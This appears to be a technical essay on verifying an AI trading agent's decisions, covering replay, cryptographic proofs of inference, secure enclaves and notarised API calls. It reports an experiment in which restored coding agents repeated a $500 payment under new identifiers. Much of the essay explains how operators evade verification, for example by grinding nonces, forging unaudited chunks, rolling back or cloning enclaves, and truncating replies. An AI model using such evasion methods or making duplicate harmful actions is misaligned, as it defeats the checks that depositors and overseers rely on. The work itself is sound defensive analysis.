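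Rinberg and colleagues wanted to stop a thief who controls a server from smuggling out the model's weights in ordinary replies. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens were branching points, where noise left more than one possible next token. If the checker would accept any of four tokens at some position, the thief's choice there can carry at most two bits. The researchers added up these limits for Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that the thief could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity, so a theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200.

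The same figure limits how far an operator can steer the output by choosing among tolerated variations, but here the limit is much less reassuring. The thief has to move a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, while the fund's operator needs only about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten) to select a verdict that has a 10% chance.

If 2% of tokens are branching points, a 300-token reply has six on average. If each offers two acceptable tokens, the operator can choose among up to $2^6 = 64$ texts, all of which would pass. The 0.5% limit allows even more. An unrestricted choice among 152,000 tokens carries 17.2 bits, so if the limit is a percentage of that capacity, 300 tokens allow up to 26 bits.

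These are upper limits. Many of the 64 texts would differ only by a synonym and reach the same verdict, and an operator who took the less likely token at every branch would stand out once the checker added up the scores. But the operator may need to depart from the seed only once. Taking the other token at one of the six branches, and following the seed everywhere else, gives six alternatives to the honest text. If each of the seven texts had an independent 10% chance of ending in "sell", the operator would find at least one text ending in "sell" 52% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the texts share much of their reasoning. The operator may not need to edit anything, since running the official seed on several types of processor could produce some of these variations.

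Exact repetition removes this freedom, which is the best reason for the fund to pay for it. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a cheaper remedy, in which the server settles near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. That would reduce the choices but not eliminate them, because rounding can also affect which tokens count as nearly tied.

A tolerant checker will also sometimes flag an honest operator's output. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate is per token, an honest 300-token reply would contain about three flagged tokens at 1%, and about 3% of such replies would contain any at 0.01%. The fund should therefore decide in advance what counts as a failed check and what happens to the trade when a check fails.

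### Paying strangers to check

Depositors without suitable hardware could pay others to do the replay. VeriLLM divides a model into slices and assigns several machines to each slice, one to run it and the rest to check it. The checkers recompute their slice from the recorded intermediate values and commit to their results. They then reveal a few randomly chosen numbers from those results, so a machine that skipped the work is likely to lose its deposit.

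The machines can be of different types, so the comparison has to tolerate rounding differences. Wang and colleagues compared the internal values of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model run on an Nvidia RTX 5090 with those from an Apple M4. Of 3,584 values, 1,240 were identical and nearly all the others were close. When the RTX 5090 ran a compressed version of the model instead, only 29 were identical, so the two cases are easy to tell apart, at least for this model.

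VeriLLM uses public randomness only for checking, not to supply the agent's seed. Its final check tests whether the published token is the one with the highest score, which makes sense only at temperature zero. At that temperature, the operator has no seed to choose but can still vary the input. They could submit ten slightly different prompts as a customer of the network and receive ten verified answers.

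Refereed re-execution reduces the work further. Several machines run the same task, and if they disagree, they trace their calculations back to the first step where the results differ. A referee recomputes only that step. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Verde that works this way, but point out that no result is final until the time for disputes has passed. The fund's order might have gone through by then. Honest machines also have to agree to the last digit, or rounding differences would start disputes.

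### Models that outsiders cannot replay

All these methods require the model's weights, so outsiders can replay an open model such as Llama or Qwen but not a closed one behind an API. The provider of a closed model could replay it for the depositors, but they would then have to trust the provider.

Many APIs also don't let users control the settings that a replay depends on. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested how far 205 models could count identical items, and recorded which settings each model accepted. Of these models, 33 offer no control over temperature: 27 OpenAI models reject the setting, five recent Anthropic models reject or silently ignore it, and one Google model ignores it. Dai and Fan also count 25 models that don't accept a seed, though it isn't clear whether some of them are among the 33.

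Replies may vary even where the provider accepts a temperature of zero. Dai and Fan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same counting test five times at that setting and recorded whether its count was right at each length. The five runs were all right or all wrong at 83% of the lengths, slightly below the 87% expected from independent draws with the same accuracy.

Outsiders can still learn something about which model they are getting. Dai and Fan found that a model's mistakes in counting long lists are distinctive enough to identify it. They sent up to 210 counting questions to each of several models sold by a reseller. All eight models they tested under Claude names behaved like the same model, and those sold under GPT and Grok names matched a single small OpenAI model. The reseller later confirmed both findings. A test like this could expose an operator who had swapped the fund's model, but it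 can't show how many times the operator ran the right one.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar check on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. They used temperature zero, where the checker needs no seed. Some companies' outputs closely matched the reference. Two others diverged, probably in large part because they used an older prompt format. The checker therefore needs the exact text that reached the model, including any hidden instructions. A dishonest company could also run the model honestly at temperature zero and cheat at other settings.

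### Whose seed the checker uses

If the operator picks the seed, re-running the model can't show whether the output was selected. Each of the fund's ten answers would pass the check with its own seed, and a more precise check would only give stronger evidence that seed 7 leads to a sale.

If the seed comes from a beacon value and an input that the operator had already registered, only one text passes the exact check. The operator can't generate seven answers and present the seventh as the official decision, because the official seed doesn't produce it.

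The checker must independently work out the official seed from the public beacon and the registered input. If they copy it from the operator's log, the operator can write seed 7 there and call it official. The checker also needs a text to replay. If the operator dislikes the official answer and publishes nothing that Monday, the depositors' only evidence is the empty decision slot.

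## What does a cryptographic proof of inference settle?

To replay a decision, depositors need the model, suitable hardware and a rule about rounding errors. With a cryptographic proof, whoever ran the model does most of the work. They attach a file to the published text, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer without having the weights or running the model.

The file proves a claim of the form

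$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

Here $y$ is the published text, $W$ the model's weights, $x$ the input, $r$ the seed, and $F$ the procedure that produces text from $W$, $x$ and $r$. The checker holds a short commitment to the weights instead of the weights. If the fund's operator runs a downloadable model, the operator makes the proof.

### From a model to a set of equations

A proof needs an $F$ that always gives the same text for the same weights, input and seed. Ordinary inference doesn't, because its rounding errors depend on the order in which a processor adds numbers. Solberg's Sable system therefore does all the model's arithmetic with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order, so every machine produces the same text. Sable multiplies matrices using integers between −127 and 127, and looks up the values of functions such as the exponential in softmax from fixed tables.

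The prover runs this integer model, records the intermediate values and commits to them. The checker then has to confirm that billions of values are consistent without recomputing them, which is possible with random combinations. Freivalds published a simple version for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a prover claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

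The last entry should be 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and multiplies both sides by the column (3, 5). On the left, the second matrix turns this column into (45, 61), and the first matrix turns that into (167, 379). The claimed product turns the same column into (167, 384), so the claim is false. The checker would have missed the error only if the second random number had been zero. For large matrices, this test takes far less work than multiplying the matrices.

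Sable uses a related method called sumcheck. It treats each matrix as a polynomial, which one can evaluate at random points $r_x$ and $r_y$ as well as at whole-numbered rows and columns. The product $C = AB$ then reduces to a single claim:

$$\tilde C(r_x, r_y) = \sum_k \tilde A(r_x, k)\,\tilde B(k, r_y)$$

Each round halves the number of terms in the sum. The prover sends a short polynomial, and the checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current total, then picks a random point to continue from. At the end, the checker has only one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$ to compare with the commitments. After $n$ rounds with polynomials of degree $d$, a false total passes with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of possible random points. In Sable's sumchecks, $|\mathbb{F}|$ is about $2^{124}$.

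These calculations wrap around at a prime number $p$, about 2.1 billion in Sable, as hours do on a clock. A dishonest prover could try to exploit this with a value that is wrong by exactly $p$. To prevent this, Sable also proves that the quantities are too small to wrap.

The prover can derive the random points by hashing everything committed so far, so no live checker is needed to supply them. The prover could retry in the hope of lucky points, but Solberg calculates an error probability of $2^{-103}$ per attempt, so even $2^{60}$ attempts would have only about a one in nine trillion chance of success.

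### What a Sable proof covers

Sable derives the seed from public values:

$$r = \text{SHA256}(\text{“seed”} \,\|\, n_c \,\|\, C_W \,\|\, \text{SHA256}(x) \,\|\, \text{policy})$$

SHA256 is a standard hash function, $n_c$ is a nonce from the client, and $C_W$ is the commitment to the weights. The policy sets the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. For each new token, the sampler hashes $r$ with the token's position and uses the result as its random draw. A proof covers this draw and the resulting choice for every token in the reply.

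A Sable proof also covers where the reply ends. It is valid only if the reply ends with a declared stop token or reaches the maximum length. Without this rule, an operator whose agent wrote "Sell if the price falls below 40 cents" could publish only "Sell", since the model did generate that word first.

Solberg's threat model treats the server as the adversary, so the checker must not take the reference values from the server. A public registry should instead supply the weight commitment and a second hash that covers the tables and other constants. Anyone can recompute both for an open model. An operator who could supply their own tables might alter the one that turns scores into sampling weights, and would then get valid proofs for the altered model.

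The checker also has to convert the declared input into tokens and compare them with those in the proof. Otherwise the operator could add "prefer to sell" before the prompt and prove a run on the longer text. The checker must also know where the nonce came from, and Solberg assumes that the checker chose it.

### The price of exactness

On one RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, Solberg's prover took 92.5 seconds to prove inference on a 4,096-token sequence by Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. A 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds. The shorter proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices, so proving a year of weekly decisions of that length would cost about $3.30. Earlier systems handled smaller models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved inference by GPT-2 in about 22 seconds, and zkLLM proved inference by models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes.

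A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without one. That would be expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but not for the fund. Because the integer model gives the same text everywhere, depositors with a suitable graphics processor can check the output more cheaply by replaying the computation for a fraction of a cent and requiring an exact match. The proof mainly helps depositors without such hardware, who can check it in 19 seconds on one processor core.

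Whole-number arithmetic makes the model somewhat worse. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-scoring token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. The loss may matter less for complete tasks, since integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the ordinary versions on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 points on school mathematics problems.

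The fund therefore has to declare the integer version as its agent. If it declares only "Qwen2.5-32B", the operator can run both versions and choose between their answers.

Sable also doesn't hide the model's weights. Each proof reveals small random parts of an encoded copy of them, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct every weight. At one proof a week that would take 365 years, but a busy provider could issue that many in a day. The system therefore suits open models, whose weights are already public.

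### Proofs that hide the weights

A company that keeps its model secret needs a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such a system, FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. The provider commits to a model once and then proves that each reply came from it.

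The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the prover handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

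The team also wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security in the proof language Lean. The proofs do not cover the prover's code, and according to Pogorelec, Anthropic has warned that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly.

FlashProve is less useful against output selection because, as Solberg points out, it doesn't check sampling. By default, a proof covers a single token and shows that it was the model's top choice after a given window of text. The fund's agent writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning would be part of that window. An operator could write the reasoning themselves, such as "This token is about to collapse. Verdict:", and then prove that the model's top choice for the next word was "sell".

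An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. Where it accepts more than one token, the operator can choose between them. The operator can also cut a reply short, and the shortened reply will still pass. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes FlashProve as supporting top-choice or fixed-seed generation. But a seed supplied by someone else doesn't protect depositors unless the proof checks that the text follows from that seed.

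The fund could avoid sampling and demand a separate default proof for each token. For a 300-token reply, each proof would cover a window of up to 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, the proofs would take about 47 minutes on one H100, which is practical once a week. Every word of the reasoning would then have to be the model's top choice, if the prompt and reply fit in the window.

### Proving only some of the layers

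*Seal, Then Sample* reduces proving time by proving only part of each run. It splits the model's computation into chunks, and the prover commits to the values that pass between them before a random challenge selects which chunks to prove. The proof always includes the first and last chunks, which connect it to the prompt and the answer. With TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them.

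The method also worked on Llama-2-70B, which has 163 chunks. The prover proved five chunks in 21 minutes, including three chosen at random from the 161 in the middle. If one of those 161 is false, the proof exposes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%.

An operator could use the unproved part to force a sale. They could run the model on a more pessimistic prompt of the same length, copy the internal values from that run into the official run at one point, and compute the rest honestly, so only one chunk would be false. If the same fault were audited repeatedly, the chance of detecting it would reach 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160, but an operator who cheats in only one week faces only one audit.

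Sampling also makes grinding possible if the prover can calculate the challenge from their own commitments, because they can retry until the audit misses a false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in the paper's GPT-2 experiment. By the paper's formula, GPT-2 has 27 chunks, 25 of them between the first and last. Even if the audit proved 24 of those 25, it would miss a single false chunk among them once in 25 attempts on average, so the search would take about a third of a second. A full proof prevents this attack because it checks every chunk.

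Like the agent's seed, the challenge therefore has to come from outside, after the prover has committed. The depositors could also demand proofs of more chunks later, up to the whole run, because the original commitments cover all of them. The fund could then prove only a few chunks in most weeks and the whole run when a trade looked suspicious.

The table compares the published systems.

| | Sable | FlashProve | *Seal, Then Sample* |
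|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion | 70 billion |
| How it checks tokens | Sampling from a fixed seed, or top choice | Top choice, or a looser test | Top choice |
| Part of the run proved | All | All, for one window | 5 of 163 chunks |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 135 MiB | 19 MB | 4.3 MiB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 46 seconds |

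### Ten nonces and ten valid proofs

Suppose the fund adopts Sable at a positive temperature and publishes a proof with every decision, but has no rule about the nonce. On Monday the operator prepares the declared input and generates ten nonces. Each gives a different seed, and the ten runs produce the same mix of answers as before. The seventh nonce produces the sale, and the operator publishes that answer with its nonce and proof.

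A depositor checks the weight commitment against the registry and the tokens against the declared input. They calculate the seed from the published nonce and verify the proof, and every check passes.

The operator could also have proved the other nine answers in about fifteen minutes, for 64 cents in total. The depositors would then have had valid proofs that the agent's answer for Monday was to hold, to buy and to sell, depending on the nonce.

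The cost of proving doesn't deter the operator, because they only have to prove the answer they publish. On Solberg's figures, computing 4,096 tokens without a proof takes about two seconds and costs about a seventh of a cent. An agent that writes long replies would be slower, because it has to generate tokens one at a time. Ten runs and one proof therefore cost about 8 cents, compared with 6.5 cents for an honest operator's single run and proof. Even the 59 runs needed for a 95% chance of getting an answer that appears once in twenty runs would add only about 8 cents to the cost of the proof.

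Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because none of the ten claims is false. The equation $y = F(W,x,r)$ is a mathematical fact about four values that holds whether or not anybody has run the model. A proof of it therefore doesn't show how many other seeds the operator tried, or even when they ran the model. Song makes a similar point about FlashProve-Next, whose proofs show that the provider has a valid record of the computation but don't show which processor carried it out.

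### When one nonce per slot is enough

The depositors can close this gap by accepting only one nonce for each decision slot, derived from a beacon value that appears after the operator has registered the input. Sable's formula then adds the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy. This fixes all the inputs to $F$, so only one text can have a valid proof.

This is stricter than an approximate replay, because the checker doesn't have to tolerate rounding errors that make several texts acceptable. The fund's rules still have to close some loopholes in how Sable forms the seed.

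The policy is part of the hash, so raising the maximum length from 500 tokens to 501 gives a new seed. If the fund hasn't fixed the policy in advance, the operator can try different maximum lengths until the agent sells. Sable can also prove several requests as a batch, with one seed derived from all their prompts. An operator could batch the fund's prompt with an unrelated one and keep changing the unrelated prompt to get new seeds. The replies in a batch must all have the same length, which makes this harder, but the fund can prevent it by accepting only proofs of a single request.

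At temperature zero, Sable's sampler ignores the nonce and its arithmetic is exact, so repeating a run never changes the answer. This apparently simpler solution is enough only if the input rule allows no choice, because otherwise the operator could test inputs before registering one.

The operator can still withhold the answer, and might claim that the integer model failed. This does sometimes happen, because Sable's $F$ has no defined output if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. If the model is open, depositors can run the calculation themselves and see whether it fails.

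The fund can publish its decision and trade immediately, then publish the proof a few minutes later. The rules then have to cover what happens if no valid proof arrives, because by then the trade may have moved the market.

### Models behind an API

If the fund uses a closed model through an API, the provider has to make the proof, because making it requires the weights and the intermediate values, which the fund's operator doesn't have.

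FlashProve-Next, Song's design for this situation, keeps the weights and any hidden instructions private and lets the provider keep serving the model in its ordinary arithmetic. It proves only a sample of the computation. At the default settings, it can accept a reply even if nearly half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song chose these limits to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly does not try to catch small changes to the output. Changing "hold" to "sell" in a 300-token reply would alter a third of one percent of its tokens.

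The design also combines the client's nonce with a new server nonce on every attempt. This stops customers from repeating a nonce to extract information about the model's hidden scores. But if the operator sends the fund's official nonce ten times, an honest server will add a different nonce each time and can return ten different answers, each with a valid proof. A dishonest provider could also try many server nonces and keep the one that produced the answer it preferred, which Song places outside the system's guarantees.

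To protect the depositors, the provider would have to accept the slot's nonce, answer it only once, and derive its own contribution so that nobody can repeat or choose it. It would also have to prove that the sampler used the result. In Song's tests with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, proving took about 103 times as long as inference. Song suggests proving about 1% of replies to limit the total overhead. At that rate, the fund would get about one proved decision every two years, unless it paid to have the rest proved.

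Providers have reasons to adopt proofs of inference. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that proving which version of a model is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. Auditors could confirm that customers get the model they evaluated, and the developer could detect tampering by its own staff. Neither use requires the provider to limit how often a customer can ask the same question.

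## What do secure hardware and notarised API calls add?

The fund's operator can't prove a closed model's computation without the provider's help, but they can offer two other kinds of evidence. They can run the agent on a processor that signs a statement about the code it ran, or have a third party join the connection to the provider and vouch for the reply. Neither shows by itself that the operator ran the agent only once. Secure hardware can also keep the operator from seeing a decision until the agent has acted on it.

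### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE), often called an enclave, is a protected area of a machine that runs code its owner can't read or alter. Remote attestation lets outsiders check which code that was. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps:

1. The machine loads a program whose source code is public and records a hash of it, called the measurement.
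2. The program takes an input and produces a result.
3. The program requests a signed statement that contains the measurement and a hash of the input and result.
4. A depositor checks the signature against the public key of the chip maker or cloud company, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and hashes the input and result to see if they match.

If everything matches, the declared program produced this result from this input. The depositor still has to trust whoever holds the signing key, and someone has to have read the program. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by changing a line of the code, a byte of the statement or the published reply, and verification detected all 210 attempts.

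Their agent ran in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, which made its replies 25% to 38% slower. Signing a statement took a tenth of a second. The enclave needed a machine that costs 19 cents an hour, about 18 times the price of the smallest machine that could run the agent without an enclave. A fund that needs the machine for an hour a week would pay about $10 a year.

If the fund uses an open model, the whole agent can run inside the enclave, so the attestation can cover the weights, the prompt and the sampler. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model this way takes at most 1.3 times as long as normal, compared with 41 to 50 times for Solberg's cryptographic proofs. With a closed model, only the connecting code can run in the operator's enclave, so the depositors need other evidence of what the provider's server returned.

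### Proving what a server replied

A TEE proxy is a small enclave program that sits between the operator and the provider. It forwards the operator's request to the named server over an encrypted connection, receives the reply and signs a statement covering the request and the reply. Anyone who trusts the enclave then knows that the server gave that reply to that request. The provider doesn't have to change anything. *πCreds* (2026) traces the approach to an earlier system, Town Crier, and points out that a single attestation can cover both fetching data and running a model on it.

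The proxy reads everything that passes through it, including the operator's password for the API. A leak would matter little for public prices, but it could expose a private prompt.

A Web Proof avoids this by using a witness who can't read the messages. It needs a witness because TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, gives both ends of a connection the same key. The operator could therefore write any reply they liked and encrypt it exactly as the server would have. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by an open-source project that makes Web Proofs, compares a record of one's own connection to a screenshot. The witness, called a notary, has to take part while the connection is open:

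1. The operator's software and the notary set up the connection to the provider together, so that neither can complete it alone.
2. The operator sends the request and receives the reply. Only the operator can read them.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the messages.
4. The operator publishes the reply, keeps the API password hidden, and proves that the published parts match the commitment.

TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes the project's newer proxy mode, in which the witness relays the encrypted messages and the operator afterwards proves that they hold the matching keys. The operator and witness exchange less data this way, but someone who can redirect the witness's connection to a fake server can deceive the witness.

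| Method | What it proves | Whom a depositor trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in an enclave | The declared code produced this output from this input | The maker of the hardware and whoever has physical access to it |
| TEE proxy | The named server gave this reply to this request | The same parties, and the server |
| Web Proof | The named server gave this reply to this request | The notary and the server |

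Depositors who weren't part of the connection can't rule out that the notary and operator invented the exchange together. TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries. That works well for a bank balance, which should be the same in every connection, but a language model may give each notary a different answer. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would solve this, but the project says it isn't practical yet.

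The software is also still maturing. According to IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, current tools support only an older version of TLS or part of the newer one, and if a server changes the format of its replies, the code that reads them can break. PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, listed a production release for the second half of 2026 but marked full support for the newer TLS as paused.

### VET and the meaning of an authentic output

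Grigor and colleagues' VET framework combines such proofs into one proof for a whole agent. Its adversary is the host, who may replace the model, tamper with inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and choose which ones to disclose. VET assumes the outside services behave as declared, so it doesn't cover a provider who colludes with the host.

The Agent Identity Document describes each component and states how to check it, for example by giving the notary's public key. A depositor's software can work out all the necessary checks from this document. It verifies each proof and then confirms that the proofs are consistent with each other, for example that the prices sent to the model are the ones the proxy fetched. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is sound if every component's proof is sound, so a weakness in one component weakens the whole.

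An execution trace $\tau$ records each text the model produced, each tool call and each tool's reply. The authentic outputs of an agent $A$ are then

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \{\,m : \text{there is a valid trace } \tau \text{ of } A \text{ in which } m \text{ appears}\,\}$$

where $m$ can be a text or an input to a tool, such as an order to sell. Soundness means that a host can't get a verifier to accept something outside $\mathcal{L}_A$, except with negligible probability.

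The model in this definition is probabilistic, so one input can lead to many valid traces. For the fund on Monday, $\mathcal{L}_A$ contains "hold", "buy" and "sell". The seventh answer passes because the definition requires only that a suitable trace exists, however many others there are.

VET also requires completeness, meaning that the verifier must accept every authentic output that comes with an honestly made proof. It therefore can't reject an operator's seventh answer just because the operator discarded the first six. To exclude selection, the definition would have to refer to a decision slot and allow only one trace per slot.

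Grigor and colleagues say that VET achieves authentication. They distinguish this from host-independent autonomy, a stronger property that they leave to future work. An agent would have this autonomy if verifiers could authenticate every output they see and the host couldn't significantly influence the agent's decisions by suppressing outputs, manipulating timing or using side channels (indirect leaks of information, such as how long a calculation takes).

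The paper lists several remaining gaps, including the host's power to choose which outputs to reveal and when, the reuse of old proofs, and the damage that a stolen notary key would do. The framework also covers only a single model that calls its tools in sequence, while newer agents often work in parallel or in hierarchies. There is also no agreed standard format for the proofs.

### What the evidence costs

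Grigor and colleagues measured the delay with short messages to five commercial models. The table gives average seconds per message.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
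| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The reported overhead is 1–20% for a TEE proxy and 15–80% for the first message with a Web Proof. By the 32nd message, a Web Proof adds 4.3 to 5.2 seconds, depending on the model, so a call takes about two to seven times as long as a direct one, and nearly eight times as long for the fastest model. The delay grows because every request resends the whole conversation, and notarising takes longer when there is more text. Running the notary inside an enclave, so that depositors need to trust its owner less, added another 12% to a session of 32 messages.

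The researchers also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which fetches prices and prediction-market odds through a TEE proxy, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for a decision with a Web Proof, and trades on a decentralised exchange. A decision took 5.80 seconds on average, compared with 4.20 seconds when the model call also went through a TEE proxy. They chose the slower version because it keeps the prompt and password private.

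Neither delay would matter to the fund, or to an operator who wants to cheat. The operator can make ten notarised decisions one after another in 58 seconds, then submit the proof of whichever decision they prefer.

Web Proofs differ from cryptographic proofs in a way that could help depositors. With a cryptographic proof, an operator who controls the seed can search first and prove only the answer they choose. A Web Proof requires the notary to take part in every attempt, because the operator can't notarise an answer they have already received. If the fund's rules accept only one notary, and it allows one model call per slot, the operator gets one usable draw. The notary would have to count calls when they begin, since the operator may read the reply before asking for a signature, and treat a dropped connection as a failed slot. VET has no such rule, and even with one, the operator could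 still make ordinary calls on the side to learn how likely a sale is.

### An agent that acts before its operator can look

An enclave can carry out a decision as well as produce evidence about it. Suppose the fund's enclave generates the key to the fund's wallet and never reveals it. At 9:00 on Monday it fetches the prices, draws a seed, runs an open model, signs any order and sends it encrypted to the exchange. The operator never sees a draft, so they can't tell which runs to discard. They also can't trade ahead of the order, which they could still do with only a beacon seed and a proof of the computation.

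Developers from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots built an early agent of this kind in 2024, called TEE_HEE, which posted on X as tee_hee_he. The enclave received the passwords of an email account and an X account and changed both to ones the developers couldn't see. It also removed the X account's phone number, connected apps and open sessions, any of which would have given the developers another way in. Immediately afterwards, it produced an attestation containing the account's name, as evidence that only this program could now log in. From then on it posted every 30 minutes.

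The developers kept some power over the agent. The language model ran outside the enclave, and they relied on OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many models, to run it faithfully. The program would print the passwords after seven days so that a human could recover the accounts. The developers could also switch the machine off at any time.

Later projects let such agents manage money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, whose agents hold their own wallets, launch tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents.

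Other services put only the key in an enclave. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) gives the example of Turnkey, where software outside the enclave requests signatures for transactions under a set of rules. This keeps a thief from copying the key. But if the fund's operator controls that software, they can run the agent ten times and request a signature only for the answer they prefer.

### Restarting the enclave and running copies

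TEE_HEE had little to lose in a power cut, but if the fund's wallet key existed only in the enclave's working memory, a power cut would lock up the depositors' money for good. So the enclave has to save its key and other records to disk. It encrypts them so that only the same program on the same machine can read them, a process called sealing. The operator can't read the sealed file, but they can keep old copies and choose which one the enclave gets after a restart.

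They can use this to repeat Monday's decision. The operator saves Sunday's file, starts the enclave and waits for the order. If the enclave sends orders to a public blockchain without encryption, the operator can read the order as it leaves. If the order isn't a sale, they block it, switch the machine off and restart with Sunday's file. The enclave has no record of the first attempt and draws a new seed. This is a rollback attack, and ten rollbacks give the operator the same choice as ten hidden runs.

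An operator can select outputs faster by running several copies of a program at once. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Forking Way* that current enclaves offer no way to distinguish two copies of the same program on the same machine. If the program uses randomness, the operator can forward the most favourable output from the copies. Their examples include a lottery whose host picks the winning ticket, and a blockchain that lets a computer add a block when its enclave draws a high enough random number, so a participant who runs ten copies gets ten draws.

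Wilde and colleagues examined 29 blockchain designs that use enclaves and found five vulnerable to copying, one of which was also vulnerable to rollback. Three of the five were already deployed or had a public test network. On one of these, Ten, a participant could start extra copies to improve their chance of being chosen to propose the next batch of transactions. The researchers reported the problems to the developers.

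### Counters and one-time keys

*Chimera* (2026) defines state continuity as the guarantee that an interrupted program resumes in the state it was in when it stopped, and observes that enclaves still lack it. The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. When the fund's enclave saves its records as version 31, it raises the counter to 31. If the operator later supplies version 30, the enclave detects that it's out of date and stops.

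If the enclave sends its order before raising the counter, the operator can read the order, cut the power and restart the enclave from its earlier state. The enclave should instead save the decision, raise the counter and only then send anything. A restart will then produce the saved decision again instead of a new one.

The counter must be kept where the operator can't reset it, and Wilde and colleagues write that most platforms no longer provide a hardware counter. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for whole virtual machines in enclaves, uses an outside party as the counter. The system groups changes into batches, and the operator can still return the machine to its state as of the last batch the outside party confirmed. For the fund, the confirmation would have to arrive before the order is sent.

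A blockchain can play the same role if the enclave records a hash of each new state on it. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, which is fast enough for a weekly decision. However, the enclave reaches the blockchain through the operator's network, so the operator could show it an old version unless the enclave has a connection to at least one honest participant.

Counters don't necessarily prevent copying. If two copies start from the same valid file and check the counter only at the start, both will pass. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) analysed 72 applications for Intel's SGX enclaves and found 14 vulnerable to copying. Three of the 14 used monotonic counters and did resist rollback. The same team had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave detect copies of itself by how they compete for the processor's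 cache. It was very accurate in tests, but it wouldn't detect copies if the operator made the ten runs one after another.

Wilde and colleagues recommend a one-time key. Each copy generates a new signing key when it starts and never saves it. Before the decision, the relying parties register one copy's public key, and afterwards they accept only an output signed with that key. The operator can generate as many answers as it likes from the other nine copies, but the relying parties will reject them. The code must also refuse to sign a second answer for the same slot.

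This could remove the fund's need to keep a wallet key in the enclave. The money could sit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that accepts one order per slot from the registered key. If the registered copy crashes, its key is lost and the slot fails. Registering a replacement would give the operator a second draw.

The fund could also derive the seed from a beacon and the registered input if the model is open and its inference is exactly repeatable. Every copy and restart would then give the same answer. This doesn't work for most closed models, because each call to the provider gets a new random draw.

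### Agents restored from checkpoints

A counter shows which saved state is the latest, but not what the agent did after saving it. Ordinary software handles this by attaching an identifier to each payment, so that a bank can recognise and ignore a repeated request. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for agents, because a restored language model may write its request differently the second time.

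In the main example, an agent sends Bob $500 and makes up an identifier for the payment. A service that Bob controls then returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to the moment before the payment, and the agent pays again under a new identifier. The bank treats this as a separate payment, so Bob gets $1,000 in total.

The researchers tested this on simulated services with the coding tool Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B. All ten restored agents paid twice, while none of the ten agents that ran without a restore did. The researchers also had an agent use a one-time approval, then restored the agent to a point where it still held the approval. The agent successfully reused the approval in both attempts when the server checked only that the signature was valid, but the server rejected every reuse when it kept a list of used approvals.

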